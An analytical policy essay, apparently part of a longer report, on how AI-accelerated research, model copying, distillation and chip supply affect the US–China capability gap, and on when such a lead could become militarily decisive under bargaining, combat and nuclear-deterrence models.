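### Speedups and self-sustaining growth

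A laboratory can become much faster without reaching the threshold for self-sustaining growth. Suppose human researchers improve software efficiency by 1% a month, and AI then takes over all the research and at once raises this rate to 10%. If λ = 1 and r = 0.8, growth falls to 8.4% a month by the time efficiency has doubled and to 3.2% by the time it has grown a hundredfold. The laboratory would still be improving its software more than three times as fast as before AI took over. But a transfer that raised its efficiency by 1% at the start would by then leave it only 0.32% ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

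With r = 1.2 and the same jump to 10%, monthly growth would rise to about 11.2% after the first doubling and 21.5% after a hundredfold increase. An observer with noisy benchmark data could hardly tell the two laboratories apart in the first few months.

METR's main figure compares average progress before and after October 2025, so it does not show whether the pace was still rising in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's documents had recently given estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. The increase from about 1.7 to METR's 1.9 came from adding unreleased models to the data, not from measuring the same thing again later.

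Cotra points out that a one-off boost from AI would wear off as ideas got harder to find, because the human workforce was growing at about the old rate. AI's contribution has to keep growing to keep progress at double its former pace. So a year of faster progress still suggests that the feedback is real and has been strengthening. It doesn't suggest that the feedback could sustain itself if compute stopped growing, because Anthropic's training compute was still increasing, even if no faster than before.

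A better test would compare how quickly software efficiency is improving with how much human and AI research effort goes into it. Tadepalli found that knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic let METR see its internal estimates of its algorithmic progress but redacted them, along with other figures.

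## What a rival gains from a copy

Anthropic withheld its figures on algorithmic progress to avoid helping other developers. But a competitor that obtained those figures, along with all of Anthropic's models and methods, would have only what Anthropic has. Because the original developer keeps its software when someone copies it, a copy alone can help a lagging rival catch up but not pull ahead.

This parity bound limits how much power a copy can shift. Suppose a leader is three times as capable as its rival, so the rival's share of their combined capability, x, is a quarter. Copying everything the leader has raises x to a half. With p(x) = x, a prize worth 10 and a war cost of 1, the leader's value of fighting falls from 6.5 to 4, which is a large loss but the most that copying can cause in this example.

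If the two states have equal resources, the bound also holds later. They start from the same point and follow the same growth law, so they stay level even if research feedback is very strong.

A rival can slightly exceed the bound if it knows things the leader does not. A rival with 80 useful ideas, 10 of them unknown to the leader, would have 110 after copying the leader's 100. It can exceed the bound by much more if it has more computers or other resources that make software productive, or if it accepts fewer restraints on using the software.

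### When the receiver is better equipped

When AI systems do all the research on a stock of computers, C, Jones's research equation becomes

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β)

Just after a copy, both sides have the same software efficiency, A, so their speeds can differ only if their computing power, C, differs. A receiver with ten times as much computing power advances 10^λ times as fast. That is 10 times as fast if parallel research loses nothing to duplication (λ = 1), but only about 3 times as fast at λ = 0.5, because many of the extra AI researchers repeat one another's work.

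If growth is exponential (λ = β) and the giver's software doubles in efficiency over a year, the receiver's software improves about ninefold at λ = 0.5 and about a thousandfold at λ = 1. The receiver's software is then about 4.5 times as efficient as the giver's in the first case and about 500 times in the second, and the receiver has ten times as many computers to run it on.

But the copy only helps such a receiver take the lead earlier, since it would soon have done so anyway. At λ = 0.5, if its software had started half as efficient as the giver's, it would have caught up in under six months without the copy.

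The United States has both better AI software and more computing power than China. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that estimated the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74% and the Chinese share at 14%. If the two countries had equal software and this ratio of about five to one held, Chinese research would advance 43% as fast as American research at λ = 0.5, and 19% as fast at λ = 1. The United States could therefore rebuild a lead it lost when China copied its software, as Parrack's figures for individual laboratories also implied.

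CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from an American think tank, says China has enough talent, energy and data to rival American developers, but a large and growing shortage of computing power. A copied model does not remove that shortage. The copy might still be worth more in China than in the United States if it were used mainly in industry. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

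Restraints can cancel a country's advantage in computing power. Suppose American developers limited capabilities research to 15% of their computing power, the cap Larsen and Dean modelled, while Chinese developers devoted 80% of theirs to it. Based on the Federal Reserve's figures for each country's share of the world's computing power, each would then put about 11% of the world's supply into improving AI. If American software also leaked, the United States would face a rival that had equal software and was improving it equally fast. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that anyone planning a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, not how large it is today.

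### What models, methods and chips change

In the research equation, a finished model raises A once, better research methods raise δ (the productivity of each researcher), and chips raise C. The table shows how a 10% increase in each would affect a rival, with λ = β = 0.5 so that percentage gains neither grow nor fade by themselves. It compares the rival with and without the transfer, at the time when its software would otherwise have improved a hundredfold.

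| Transfer | What rises by 10% | Gain in software efficiency | Gain in number of AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | A | 10% | 10% |
| Research methods | δ | 58% | 58% |
| Chips | C | 25% | 38% |

The model gives the rival a head start but doesn't change its growth rate. A better method raises the growth rate until the point when the rival would have found the method on its own. If the rival would have found it by the time its software had improved tenfold, the gain stops growing at 26%. This makes methods the most valuable of the three in the example, but also the hardest to value, because nobody knows what a rival is about to discover.

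Methods can also determine whether later gains compound. In the earlier example based on Burtsev's model, gains faded because only 60% of AI's potential contribution got through the development process, which kept the reproduction number at 0.9. If a copied testing procedure raised that share to 70%, the reproduction number would rise to 1.05 and gains would start to compound.

In the simplest version of the model, extra computing power does not affect the reproduction number. It speeds up research, but it also makes the easy ideas run out faster. Burtsev notes that it can matter indirectly, for instance by shortening the development cycle or letting more AI-written work through testing.

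Chip supply also limits how much a rival can use the software it already has. Observatorio Global UDLAP, summarising a South China Morning Post article from July 2026, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot had suspended new subscriptions because it was severely short of computing power, so a second good model would have done little to help its customers. Six months earlier, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu had warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up, citing American chip controls. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that one analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips.

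The number of AI workers is compute (C) multiplied by software efficiency (A), so giving a rival either chips or software makes the other more valuable to it. If a rival can run a thousand AI workers, doubling its chips adds a thousand more. If better software already lets it run ten thousand on the same chips, doubling them adds ten thousand. A government that has let good software leak therefore has more reason to hold on to its chips.

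### Gains that return to the giver

A gain that one state passes to another may come back in the form of new discoveries. Burtsev represents this with a matrix K, whose entries are

K_ij = g_ij/σ_i

Here g_ij is how strongly a gain by actor j raises the research productivity of actor i, and σ_i is how quickly further progress gets harder for i. For two states, K₁₁ and K₂₂ are the reproduction numbers each would have alone, while K₁₂ and K₂₁ measure the effect of each state's gains on the other. The group's reproduction number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, or spectral radius. As with the two equal laboratories that shared their gains, this number can be above 1 even when no member could sustain the process alone.

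For two states that are each below 1, the condition is

K₁₂ × K₂₁ > (1 − K₁₁)(1 − K₂₂)

Suppose the leader's own number is 0.9 and the follower's is 0.6, so the right side is 0.04. If the leader's gains reach the follower with a strength of 0.5, a return flow of just over 0.08 is enough to push the group's number above 1. With a return flow of 0.3, the group's number is about 1.17. If both states work at the same pace, a gain in either one spreads until the follower has gained about 0.9% for every 1% the leader has gained.

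If the rival shares nothing in return, the left side is zero and the group's number is only 0.9, the larger of the two individual numbers. A rival that steals research and keeps its own results secret can catch up, but the theft cannot start a joint explosion.

Some borrowing runs in both directions. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that by July 2026 prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. But those models may contribute much less to American research, which is what matters for K, than to American products.

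Burtsev also simulated three kinds of research network. In the first, closed laboratories have strong internal feedback and share little. In the second, an open ecosystem, members are individually weaker but share a great deal. In the third, a global competition, rival blocs spend more on research, and advances pass between them slowly and unevenly. The simulations use the same two thresholds as Burtsev's single-laboratory scenarios.

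| Network | Research effort | Feedback delay, years | Years to lower threshold | Interval to upper threshold, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The open ecosystem gets from the lower threshold to the upper one fastest, although it puts in the least effort. Burtsev chose all these values for illustration, and they may not resemble any real network. If the pattern is right, a leader that shares its research gives up some of its lead and also makes someone, possibly the leader itself, reach the upper threshold sooner. A government worried about the safety of very capable AI would see that earlier arrival as a drawback even if it had no rival.

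### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A rival can match the leader by copying only if the leader's advances are within its reach. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson considers what might happen if they are not, and asks whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone.

Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size. But AI that could do physical as well as mental work would let a country turn its output into more labour, and that labour into more output, so growth could speed up as the economy got larger. If each country's growth depended only on its own output, the largest economy would eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth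 significantly.

Trade is one objection, because countries that trade extensively grow as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries formed a bloc with the remaining three quarters, the bloc would pull away from the United States. In Davidson's illustrative equation, where growth is proportional to the square of output, the bloc's output would approach infinity by the time the American economy had grown by only 50%.

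A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States might get there through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce a little over 70% of the total. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

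Cutting off trade would hurt the leader too, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But in Davidson's example, where output falls threefold everywhere, a country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its economy were doubling every year or faster, it would recover quickly, and it might win favourable terms just by threatening to cut off trade.

A bloc would also have a commitment problem. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can then do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who expects this has a reason not to join. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would have a government to prevent such a split.

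Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Others can copy the discoveries a leader has to make, and such copying helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for long periods. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 reasoning model included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used to answer a question. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Foreign customers can also train their own models on a leader's outputs, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

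AI labour is most useful in combination with factories, materials and workers, and most of those are outside the United States. For example, American AI systems might instruct German workers on how to build advanced robots in existing German factories. Those robots would then be in Germany, along with the machines that make the next generation of robots. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that its own companies want to make.

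Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. In the most likely version, the United States and its allies extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A state that sells its AI services abroad and publishes its results has already given up most of its chance of dominance by this route, so refusing one more transfer would not restore it.

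A company might coordinate such an effort more easily than a country. But after gaining a monopoly on frontier AI, it would have to build up more physical capital than the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a competitor caught up, its factories and machines would have to double every month. Davidson thought this unlikely, but later found it more plausible for a company that had already gone through a software intelligence explosion.

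A country could also use a temporary economic lead to claim much of the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth, and it would keep that advantage after rivals had copied its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of that energy, and rivals who saw this coming would have good reason to resist.

### Copying from an automated laboratory

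How quickly technology spread in the past may be a poor guide if AI systems do the research. Ideas spread when researchers change jobs, talk to friends and sometimes work as spies, all of which happens at human speed. If the leader's progress became 100 times as fast and a rival's engineers still needed six months to copy a product, their copy would be 50 years out of date at the old rate of progress.

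An automated laboratory might also leak less. Few or no people would know its most important secrets, and it could use its own AI to defend its networks. On this view, a leader would not need the large government effort Davidson describes to stay ahead, because much of the diffusion would stop once people were no longer involved in the research.

The reply is convincing if only one side has advanced AI. If the follower's AI is nearly as good, it can speed up copying as well, and a copier starts with clues the inventor did not have. A great deal of technology also spreads through sales and publications rather than leaks, and a company whose researchers are all AI systems would still want customers.

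If ideas spread more slowly, however, a rival could no longer pick up a leader's methods within a few months, and would gain much more from receiving them in a deal. Kokotajlo's argument that shared progress shrinks a time lead depends on ideas continuing to spread.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

In late 2026, Chinese developers could still expect to match most public American models within months. Raschka (2026) compared models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed models available to the public in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On 3 December, the strongest open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew only because another 29 days had passed. A lag measured this way therefore depends partly on who has released a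 model most recently.

Other measurements give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models on its own set of benchmarks, some of them unpublished. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. In an evaluation two months earlier, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier.

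The lag also differs between skills. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber skills, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test in July, found a wide gap in the most advanced cyber skills. The test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most capable models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 did so with none. A rival that seems only a few months behind on average could therefore still gain a lot from a model strong in one militarily useful skill.

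There are signs that the gap between American and Chinese models widened again in the second half of 2026. The Chinese commentator 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, suggests that recursive self-improvement may be part of the reason American models have regained their lead. On the latest version of an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and ranked twelfth. It had ranked fourth before the firm switched to harder tests in October. The drop in rank is therefore weak evidence of a recent change, although 祁 argues that the new tests reveal a difference the old ones missed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models might trail by up to nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

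These lags give a rough estimate of what China would gain from a model that American companies replaced six months ago. If China is three months behind, it already has a better model and gains almost nothing. If it is eight months behind, the old model saves it two months. All these measurements compare public models, though. Laboratories usually have stronger unreleased models, and handing over one of those would be a much larger concession.

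### What distillation already transfers

Part of China's position depends on continued access to American technology. tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training environments and the use of American models in Chinese research. They single out distillation because it may contribute a great deal and American companies could act against it.

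The most detailed public figures on distillation come from Anthropic. SCSP, an American think tank, collects them in its October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies, which it said had used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic |
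|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

Anthropic dated the Alibaba exchanges to between 22 April and 5 June 2026, an average of about 640,000 a day. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the exchange counts, and they cover different periods, so comparing them is not a reliable way to tell which company copied most.

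It is also unclear how much these exchanges helped. SCSP warns that a narrowing gap is not proof of distillation, since Chinese companies have also made real engineering advances. Distillation gives a company examples of what a stronger model can do, but not its weights or the methods that produced it. The company still has to train its own model on its own computers. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's suggestion that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories get close to American performance with far less computing power.

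If that is right, China's lag would be longer without distillation, so today's lag understates how much a formal concession could help China after a successful crackdown. Suppose China is six months behind while distillation continues and would be nine months behind without it. A model that American companies had replaced six months earlier would be worth nothing to China today, but would save it three months once the crackdown had taken full effect. Tolerating distillation would give China the same three-month benefit for as long as the copying continued.

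## How large a capability lead must be to become decisive

A concession that saves a rival three months matters only if three months of AI progress would change who could win a war. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that power depends on the gap between rivals' AI capabilities, and that no particular level of AI, including superintelligence, guarantees victory to the first country to reach it. If the United States built superintelligence a week before China, it would not automatically become supreme, and China would probably remain a great power as long as its AI stayed nearly as good.

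Delaney takes a decisive advantage to mean a negligible chance of failing to achieve one's aims against any adversary. If "negligible" means 1%, a state could need a lead of anywhere from threefold to almost ten thousandfold, depending on how capability turns into power.

### The same lead with different odds

A common formula for the chance of winning a conflict is

p(x) = x^a / [x^a + (1 − x)^a]

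Here x is one side's share of the two sides' combined capability. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) calls the exponent *a* the "decisiveness parameter"; it is unrelated to the *a* in Burtsev's model. A side twice as capable as its rival has x = 2/3. With *a* = 4, its chance of winning is 2⁴/(2⁴ + 1), or 94%.

When a = 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of capability. When a is above 1, the curve is steep near equality, so a small advantage shifts the odds most when the two sides are evenly matched. The slope at equality is a, which plays the same role as the slope b in Fearon's model. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes the extremes. As a approaches zero, the outcome becomes a lottery in which strength has no effect, and as a grows without limit, the stronger side always wins, however small its lead.

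The link could also have a threshold some way from equality, so that a lead would make no difference until it reached a critical size and would then settle the contest. The table uses a tenfold lead as an example of this threshold.

| Link from capability to power | Chance of winning with a twofold lead | Lead needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, a = 0.5 | 59% | 9,801 times |
| Proportional, a = 1 | 67% | 99 times |
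| Steep near equality, a = 4 | 94% | 3.2 times |
| Threshold at a tenfold lead | 50% | 10 times |

A proportional link makes most sense if the two sides are racing to find the best idea. Suppose one side has 200 research teams, the other has 100 equally good ones, and the side with the best idea wins. Every team is equally likely to find it, so the larger side wins two times in three. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) comes close to a proportional link by assuming that a nation's total AI computing power determines its national power.

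Economic strength may also grow roughly in proportion to AI capability. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a country's economic strength to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Twice as many AI workers might do up to twice as much work. In war, an advantage can have a much larger effect.

### How small advantages add up in battle

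During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester modelled two forces that shoot at each other, each losing fighters in proportion to the number of enemies firing. If 200 fighters meet 100 equally good ones, the larger force fires twice as many shots at half as many targets. It wipes out the smaller force and has 173 fighters left, the square root of 200² − 100². In this model, a force's strength rises with the square of its numbers, and the stronger side always wins.

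Real battles are less predictable. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) estimated the exponent a from historical records. The estimate was 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, which gives an army twice the size of its enemy a 62% chance of winning. It was 3.42 for 188 observations from the Second World War, which raises that chance to 91%.

These estimates suggest that battle became more decisive, but they are not strictly comparable. The seventeenth-century data are counts of soldiers, while the later data are ratios of "combat power". Jia and Skaperdas also warn that the historians who coded the battles already knew who had won.

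An army's advantage can be larger over a whole war than in a single battle. Suppose an army has a 62% chance of winning each battle, and whichever side wins at least five of nine battles wins the war. If the battles are independent, the army has a 77% chance of winning the war.

Better technology may not have the same effect as greater numbers. *On the Production of Victory* (2002), Rotte and Schmidt's study of battles between 1600 and 1973, found that numbers mattered throughout the period. According to Jia and Skaperdas, it found no statistically significant effect of superior technology on an attacker's chance of success. Better leadership raised that chance by about 45 percentage points, better intelligence by 26 and better logistics by 20. AI might improve intelligence and logistics, and a technological gap wider than any in the data might matter more. But the study gives little reason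 to assume that a twofold lead in AI is worth as much as a twofold lead in troops.

### The dominance doctrine

Some writers expect AI to create an advantage that no number of troops could offset. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and describes it in three steps. First, automated AI research widens the leader's advantage until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that give it a decisive advantage. Finally, it uses that advantage, or the threat of it, to stop every other AI programme.

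Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies sped up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. If the process led to superintelligence, they think whoever owned it could gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning complete control over their rivals. They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys critical infrastructure.

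Some military skills may well have thresholds. In the British and American governments' test on the Chrome browser, for example, Kimi K3 could not produce a single attack of the most serious kind. Although it was only months behind on average, it was useless to anyone who needed such an attack. But defenders can repair flaws, and breaking one browser falls far short of controlling a rival state.

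The doctrine's first step is also overstated. A percentage lead keeps growing only if research feedback is strong enough and little leaks to rivals. Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction, in a pitch deck, that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later cycles. In December 2026, the strongest open Chinese model was still only about three months behind on Raschka's measure.

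Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question the idea that a certain level of AI would dominate every lower level. They suggest that AI at level 30 might be decisive against level 15 but not against level 29. So a state could reach a level first and still not dominate, because its rivals would be too close behind.

It may be impossible to know in advance how large a capability lead must be to become decisive. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical point before superintelligence arrives. As with the imagined jumps in Fearon's model, leaders might fight over a threshold that does not exist or fail to notice a real one.

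### Thirty years of industrial progress

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used history to estimate how long a decisive lead would have to be. He compared states using Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point advantage means about a 90% chance of winning. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful state would have been at least 400 points ahead of the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, by 1860 iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete, and the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910.

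This was the basis for the estimate that 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if progress became 10 to 100 times faster. (The later correction concerned how easily a project could hold such a lead.)

The lead time a state needs shrinks in proportion to the doubling time of capability, provided that power depends on the ratio between the two sides' capabilities and everything speeds up together. A 400-point Elo advantage means odds of ten to one, which requires a tenfold capability lead if the odds are proportional to that ratio. A tenfold lead takes 33 years if capability doubles every ten years, 3.3 years if it doubles every year, and about four months if it doubles every five weeks.

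However, in Kokotajlo's comparison the Germany of 1939 arrives in 1910 with its tanks and aircraft already built. A lead in AI research is more like having the blueprints. If a country replaces its weapons evenly over 30 years, a 30-year lead lets it replace all of them before its rivals have the same designs. With a lead of 0.3 years and factories running at the old speed, it can replace only 1%. For the shorter lead to give the same advantage, production must also become 100 times faster.

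Even if production did keep up, present leads would be decisive only after an extreme acceleration in progress. Most estimates put China three to nine months behind the United States. For a lead of that length to equal 30 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, progress would have to be 40 to 120 times as fast as it was then. Kokotajlo equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace, but with a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years.

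Rivals could also join forces. If capabilities simply add up, a leader twice as capable as each of two rivals only matches the two combined. Kokotajlo thought coalition members would find it hard to share AI research, because the research depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face. That obstacle would matter less if AI systems did the research and the members could exchange model weights.

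### Weapons, factories and time

In *Engines of Power* (2021), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe emphasize the industry behind a military's most important weapons. They compare AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that changed war through many separate uses and through factory output. Britain had 154 military aircraft in 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the First World War, partly because electricity had made mass production possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe Ding and Dafoe's view differently, as the claim that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones.

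The military effects of electricity took decades to appear. Industrial dynamos arrived in the 1870s, but by 1914 only about half the British battle fleet had guns that a central director could aim and fire electrically. The US Navy took around 15 years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. The electric rays that writers of the time predicted would destroy whole armies never appeared, and electricity mattered far more for communications.

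AI could spread faster than electricity did, because it can help with the engineering and reorganisation that a new technology requires. Building factories, test flights and training would still take time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite slow progress in robotics as a reason to doubt that AI will soon speed up weapons production enough for a decisive advantage.

Better AI may not make up for fewer weapons. In Lanchester's model, a force outnumbered two to one needs fighters four times as effective to match its opponent. By the same rule, AI that doubles the effectiveness of every drone is worth about as much as having 41% more drones.

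A slow process can still favour one side. Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology gives the most benefit to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. Russia pioneered radio jamming in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from taking full advantage of electrification. On this view, a state without the engineers, computers and factories to use a copied model would gain little military power from it. China has all three, though it is short of computers, so it could make more use of a copy than most countries.

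### Nuclear deterrence

A state can be far weaker than its rival and still deter it with nuclear weapons. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists what an attacker must do to disarm a nuclear power safely: prevent a launch on warning, find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the silos, stop any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

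The attacker must succeed at all of these tasks. Suppose the defender has 600 nuclear warheads. If the attacker destroys 95% of them and intercepts 90% of the rest, three still hit their targets on average. If it manages 99% at both stages, the average falls to 0.06. An attacker that cannot accept the loss of a single city therefore gains little from a capability lead until the lead is very large, enough to make its strike almost perfect.

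Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could cross that threshold. States can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack on the whole arsenal would probably miss some weapons, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let its holder get its way with negligible losses. A leader might be almost certain to win but still hold back because it could lose several cities.

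Pimpale thinks a large AI lead could overcome these obstacles by the mid-2030s. Satellites with radar and lasers could find submarines, underwater drones could follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop the surviving missiles. The argument depends on cost, because a defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile runs out of money first. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold, even without progress in robotics, mainly by automating engineering and administration.

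A tenfold cut would make the interceptor in this example cost the same as the missile. Pimpale also imagines interceptors at $100,000, which would take a hundredfold cut. Research and administration made up about 50% to 70% of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined. Eliminating all of it would reduce costs only two- to threefold, so the rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. If the rival had similar AI, its missiles would get cheaper too, and the original ten-to-one cost ratio would return.

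Deterrence may also weaken with time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons probably only give a state time to make its forces harder to destroy, and that a state without a comparable AI base will not do this fast enough. If so, a lead that is not decisive in its first year might become decisive after ten, provided the leader can keep it that long.

### The price of the older model

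The shape of the link also determines when a concession does the most damage. In the earlier example with a growth exponent of m = 2, a leader that is a year ahead gives its rival a model that the leader's own laboratories replaced six months ago. The table shows the leader's chance of winning a war without the transfer and with it.

| Month | Ratio lead | Flat, a = 0.5 | Proportional, a = 1 | Steep, a = 4 | Threshold at a tenfold lead |
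|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 → 1.25 | 55% → 53% | 60% → 56% | 84% → 71% | 50% → 50% |
| 18 | 3 → 2 | 63% → 59% | 75% → 67% | 99% → 94% | 50% → 50% |
| 23 | 13 → 7 | 78% → 73% | 93% → 88% | Over 99.9% in both cases | 100% → 50% |

If the link between the capability lead and the chance of winning is steep near equality, the leader's chance of winning drops by about 13 percentage points immediately after the transfer. That loss shrinks to almost nothing by month 23, when the leader is so far ahead that the transfer no longer matters. If the link is proportional, the loss is largest around month 18. The leader remains more likely to win than the rival in every case.

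The concession delays the leader's decisive advantage by about 20 days. The leader's ratio lead keeps growing either way, and it reaches the tenfold threshold after 22.7 months without the transfer and 23.3 months with it. At month 23, the leader would therefore be certain to win without the transfer but would face an even contest with it. The leader loses its decisive advantage permanently only if progress slows, or more of its technology leaks, before those 20 days are over.

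## Power that shifts even when nothing is conceded

In Fearon's territorial model, a home state that stands firm and avoids war has the same land and the same odds of winning a war the next year. A leader in AI cannot keep the balance of power fixed by standing firm. If AI progress strongly speeds up further AI research, the leader pulls further ahead even when it concedes nothing.

In the earlier example, a leader that is a year ahead can hand over an older model, and power is proportional to capability. If the leader refuses, its chance of winning a war rises from 60% today to 93% after 23 months. If it hands over the model, its chance drops to 56% at first but still reaches 88%. The concession therefore lowers the leader's chance by about 5 percentage points compared with refusing. A comparison with today's balance would miss this loss, because the leader ends up much stronger either way.

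Comparing the concession with refusal is the right way to measure the loss it causes. But the 5-point figure depends on the assumption that the rival does nothing while its chance of winning falls from 40% to 7%. The rival may prefer to fight before its chance falls that far.

### Powell's condition for war

Powell worked out when a declining state would rather fight than bargain. As before, the prize is worth 1 per period and B = 1/(1 − δ) in total. M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what the rising and declining states, respectively, can expect from fighting in period t.

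To buy peace, the rising state can give up the entire prize for this period and promise a share of it later. But nobody will believe a promise to accept less than M₁(t+1) from the next period on, because the rising state could then get that much by fighting. The most that peace can offer the declining state is therefore 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. It fights if M₂(t) is larger, which rearranges to

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

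The left side is the growth in the rising state's power over one period, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. So bargaining fails if power shifts by more in a single period than a war would destroy.

Suppose δ = 0.9, so the whole prize is worth 10, and a war would destroy a tenth of it. The leader has a 60% chance of winning this year and 80% from next year on. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 to the leader and 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 to the rival, so peace saves 1. Fighting next year will be worth 7.2 to the leader, or 6.48 discounted to today. The leader's power grows by 6.48 − 5.4 = 1.08, which is more than the 1 that peace saves, so the rival attacks.

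Peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52 to the rival, even if it gets the whole prize this year and the leader keeps every promise it could credibly make. Both sides would prefer a settlement worth 4 to the rival and 6 to the leader to fighting, but the leader would have no reason to honour it next year. If the leader's chance of winning were going to rise only to 75%, peace could be worth up to 3.93 to the rival, and the two could agree.

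For very patient states, a war is justified only if the leader's chance of winning would otherwise rise by more than d/(1 − d), the same threshold as in Powell's version of the jump. That is 11 percentage points for a war that destroys a tenth of the prize and 100 points for one that destroys half. No shift in power could therefore justify a war that destroyed more than half the prize, at least for a government that values its survival no more highly than the model assumes. The danger between nuclear powers lies mainly in less destructive ways of stopping a rival.

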